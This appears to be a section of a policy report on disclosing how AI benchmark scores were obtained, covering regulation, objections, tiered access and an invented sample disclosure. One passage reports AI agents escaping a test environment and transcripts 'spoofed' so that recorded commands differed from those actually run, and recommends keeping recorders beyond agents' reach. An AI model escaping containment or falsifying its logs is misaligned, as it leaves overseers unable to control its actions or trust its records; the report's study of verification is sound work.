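Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess the most serious risks. Their tests should match what people misusing the model could realistically do, and the tools and harnesses that users are likely to have. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed model report, including random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the binding EU AI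 Act.

This arrangement handles under-elicitation in dangerous-capability tests much better than inflated launch scores. A company could fully comply with the safety chapter and still publish a coding score without naming the harness. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on transparency, but most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies.

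The AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as some software used in hiring. Gertler and colleagues point out that this documentation must cover how the system's components fit together and how the developer tested it. They also cite a Colorado law on automated decisions and a South Korean AI law with related duties. These rules cover particular systems or uses, so they would rarely apply to a general model's benchmark score.

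California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to describe how far outside evaluators took part. A summary could meet this requirement without stating the token budget or the number of attempts. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published voluntary draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark evaluations.

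Gertler and colleagues expect leaderboards and large buyers to have more influence than legislators. A leaderboard could refuse entries without a completed form, and a hospital or government department could require one before signing a contract. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that a leaderboard could display the details beside each score and group entries that used the same harness. It could do both without running any models itself.

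### Objections to disclosure

The extra work is the weakest objection to recording a setup. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two public harnesses to save a manifest at the end of every run. After that, each new record takes almost no effort. Measuring the effect of a setup takes far more work because it requires more runs. It is therefore sensible to require a description of every setup, but extra measurements only for claims that depend on them, such as a claim that one model is better than another.

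Trade secrets justify withholding prompts and code, but not the basic facts about a setup. Gertler and colleagues compare harness records to the lists of components that many software suppliers now provide. Buyers can check such a list for parts with known security flaws without seeing the source code.

Security is a reason not to publish the harness used in a dangerous-capability test. The developer can still publish the scores with and without that harness, the budget, and whether safeguards were active. Attackers can learn even from this that a better harness is worth building, but regulators and defenders need to know it too.

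**Contamination** is a risk when developers publish complete transcripts, because these often contain test questions and successful answers that may end up in the training data of later models. Publishing a list of settings does not carry this risk unless the listed prompts include test tasks. Developers can give evaluators the transcripts under terms that forbid publishing them or training on them.

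The hardest objection is that nobody can check the disclosure. A company could say it tried five setups when it tried fifty. As a partial remedy, it could publish a cryptographic hash of its configuration file with its score. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a different one, so the company could not later substitute another file without detection. The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider could recover a simple setting, such as a step limit, by hashing every likely value.

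But a hash proves only that the file has not changed since the company published the hash. It does not prove that the company used that file in the test, and it is useless if nobody keeps the original. Automatic records can also be wrong. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, independent investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been "spoofed in places", all on a small scale. In those places, the recorded commands differed from the ones the agents ran. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the recorder beyond the agent's reach and comparing its records with independent observations.

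These problems justify checking disclosures but not withholding them. A specific statement is useful even before anyone verifies it because, unlike a bare score, it gives critics something to test. An employee, a leaked file or a failed attempt to reproduce the score could later show the statement to be false.

### Three levels of access

Most of the objections apply to publishing everything, so developers can answer them by giving different readers different amounts of detail:

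| Who receives it | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A short summary of the setup, its cost and how the team tuned it | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Outside evaluators | Prompts, tool definitions, transcripts, tuning records, and the harness as code or a sealed program | Whether they can reproduce the score, and how much the harness adds |
| Regulators | A sealed copy of everything, deposited before publication | Whether the other two groups received accurate information |

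The public summary should appear directly below the score, in plain language. Academic researchers seldom have trade secrets to protect, so they can usually also publish the full configuration, except for private test questions and dangerous material.

Evaluators need the second level because a summary cannot reveal every problem. A developer might truthfully write that its prompt contains no answers to test tasks, yet the prompt might include advice that fits only a few of those tasks, which someone would have to read the prompt to find out. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluators, it should disclose this, along with any right it has to approve their report.

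The sealed copy is for disputes and would stay closed unless, for example, an evaluator could not reproduce an important score, an employee reported a false statement, or the model caused serious harm. A regulator could then compare the copy's hash with the published one and inspect the records without having to read them all. If someone had altered 25 of 500 transcripts, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time, although the inspector would still have to recognise the alteration.

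Applying this third level to every benchmark score would be expensive, and few regulators have the staff for it. It makes most sense for dangerous-capability tests and for safety results that a developer uses to justify a release. For an ordinary coding score, a deposit with an independent archive would probably be enough. The EU code already has versions of the first and third levels for serious risks, under which developers give the AI Office a detailed report and sometimes publish a summary.

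Some of the details a summary should disclose depend on the type of test. For a dangerous-capability test, it should say whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested. For a safety test, it should say whether all customers receive the system prompt used in the test and, if some do not, give the results without it.

### A sample disclosure

Suppose an invented company announces that its new model, Larch 2, scores 72% on an invented benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Its best-known rival scores 69%. A complete public summary could look like this:

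| Field | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch 2, version of 3 November 2026, high reasoning setting |
| Test | CodeRepair 1.2, all 500 tasks, with the benchmark's own grader |
| Dates | 10 to 14 November 2026 |
| Harness | Our own, version 0.9. Customers do not receive it. |
| Instructions | A system prompt of 1,900 words, written without looking at the test tasks. We have not published it. |
| Tools | Command line, file editor and code search, with no internet access |
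| Context | The harness summarises older steps after 100,000 tokens |
| Limits per task | 150 steps, 2 million tokens and 60 minutes |
| Attempts | Larch 2 writes three repairs. The harness submits one, chosen with tests that Larch 2 wrote. |
| Results | 71.4%, 72.0% and 72.6% in three runs, with an average of 72.0% |
| Cost | $2.40 per task on average |
| Tuning | We tried 14 setups on 120 other tasks and ran only the best one on CodeRepair |
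| Faults | Server failures interrupted four attempts, which we repeated. We excluded no tasks. |
| Training data | We have not checked whether it contains any of the test tasks |
| Score in a public harness | 66%, with one repair per task |
| Rival's score | 69%, which we measured in the same public harness with the same limits. We did not tune a harness for the rival. |
| Full records | Available to approved evaluators. We published a hash of the configuration with this score. |

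The summary gives rivals little to copy, but it changes how a reader should understand the announcement. Larch 2 scored six points higher in its developer's setup, which includes writing three repairs and choosing among them. The company tuned that setup on other tasks and reported every final run, so the 72% is unlikely to be just the luckiest of 14 results. The score may still be too high if the training data contained some of the test tasks.

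In the only harness used for both models, Larch 2 scored 66% and its rival scored 69%. The company's engineers can reach 72% with Larch 2, but customers cannot buy the system that achieved that score. A chart comparing the scores from the shared harness would be fairer for customers choosing between the two models.
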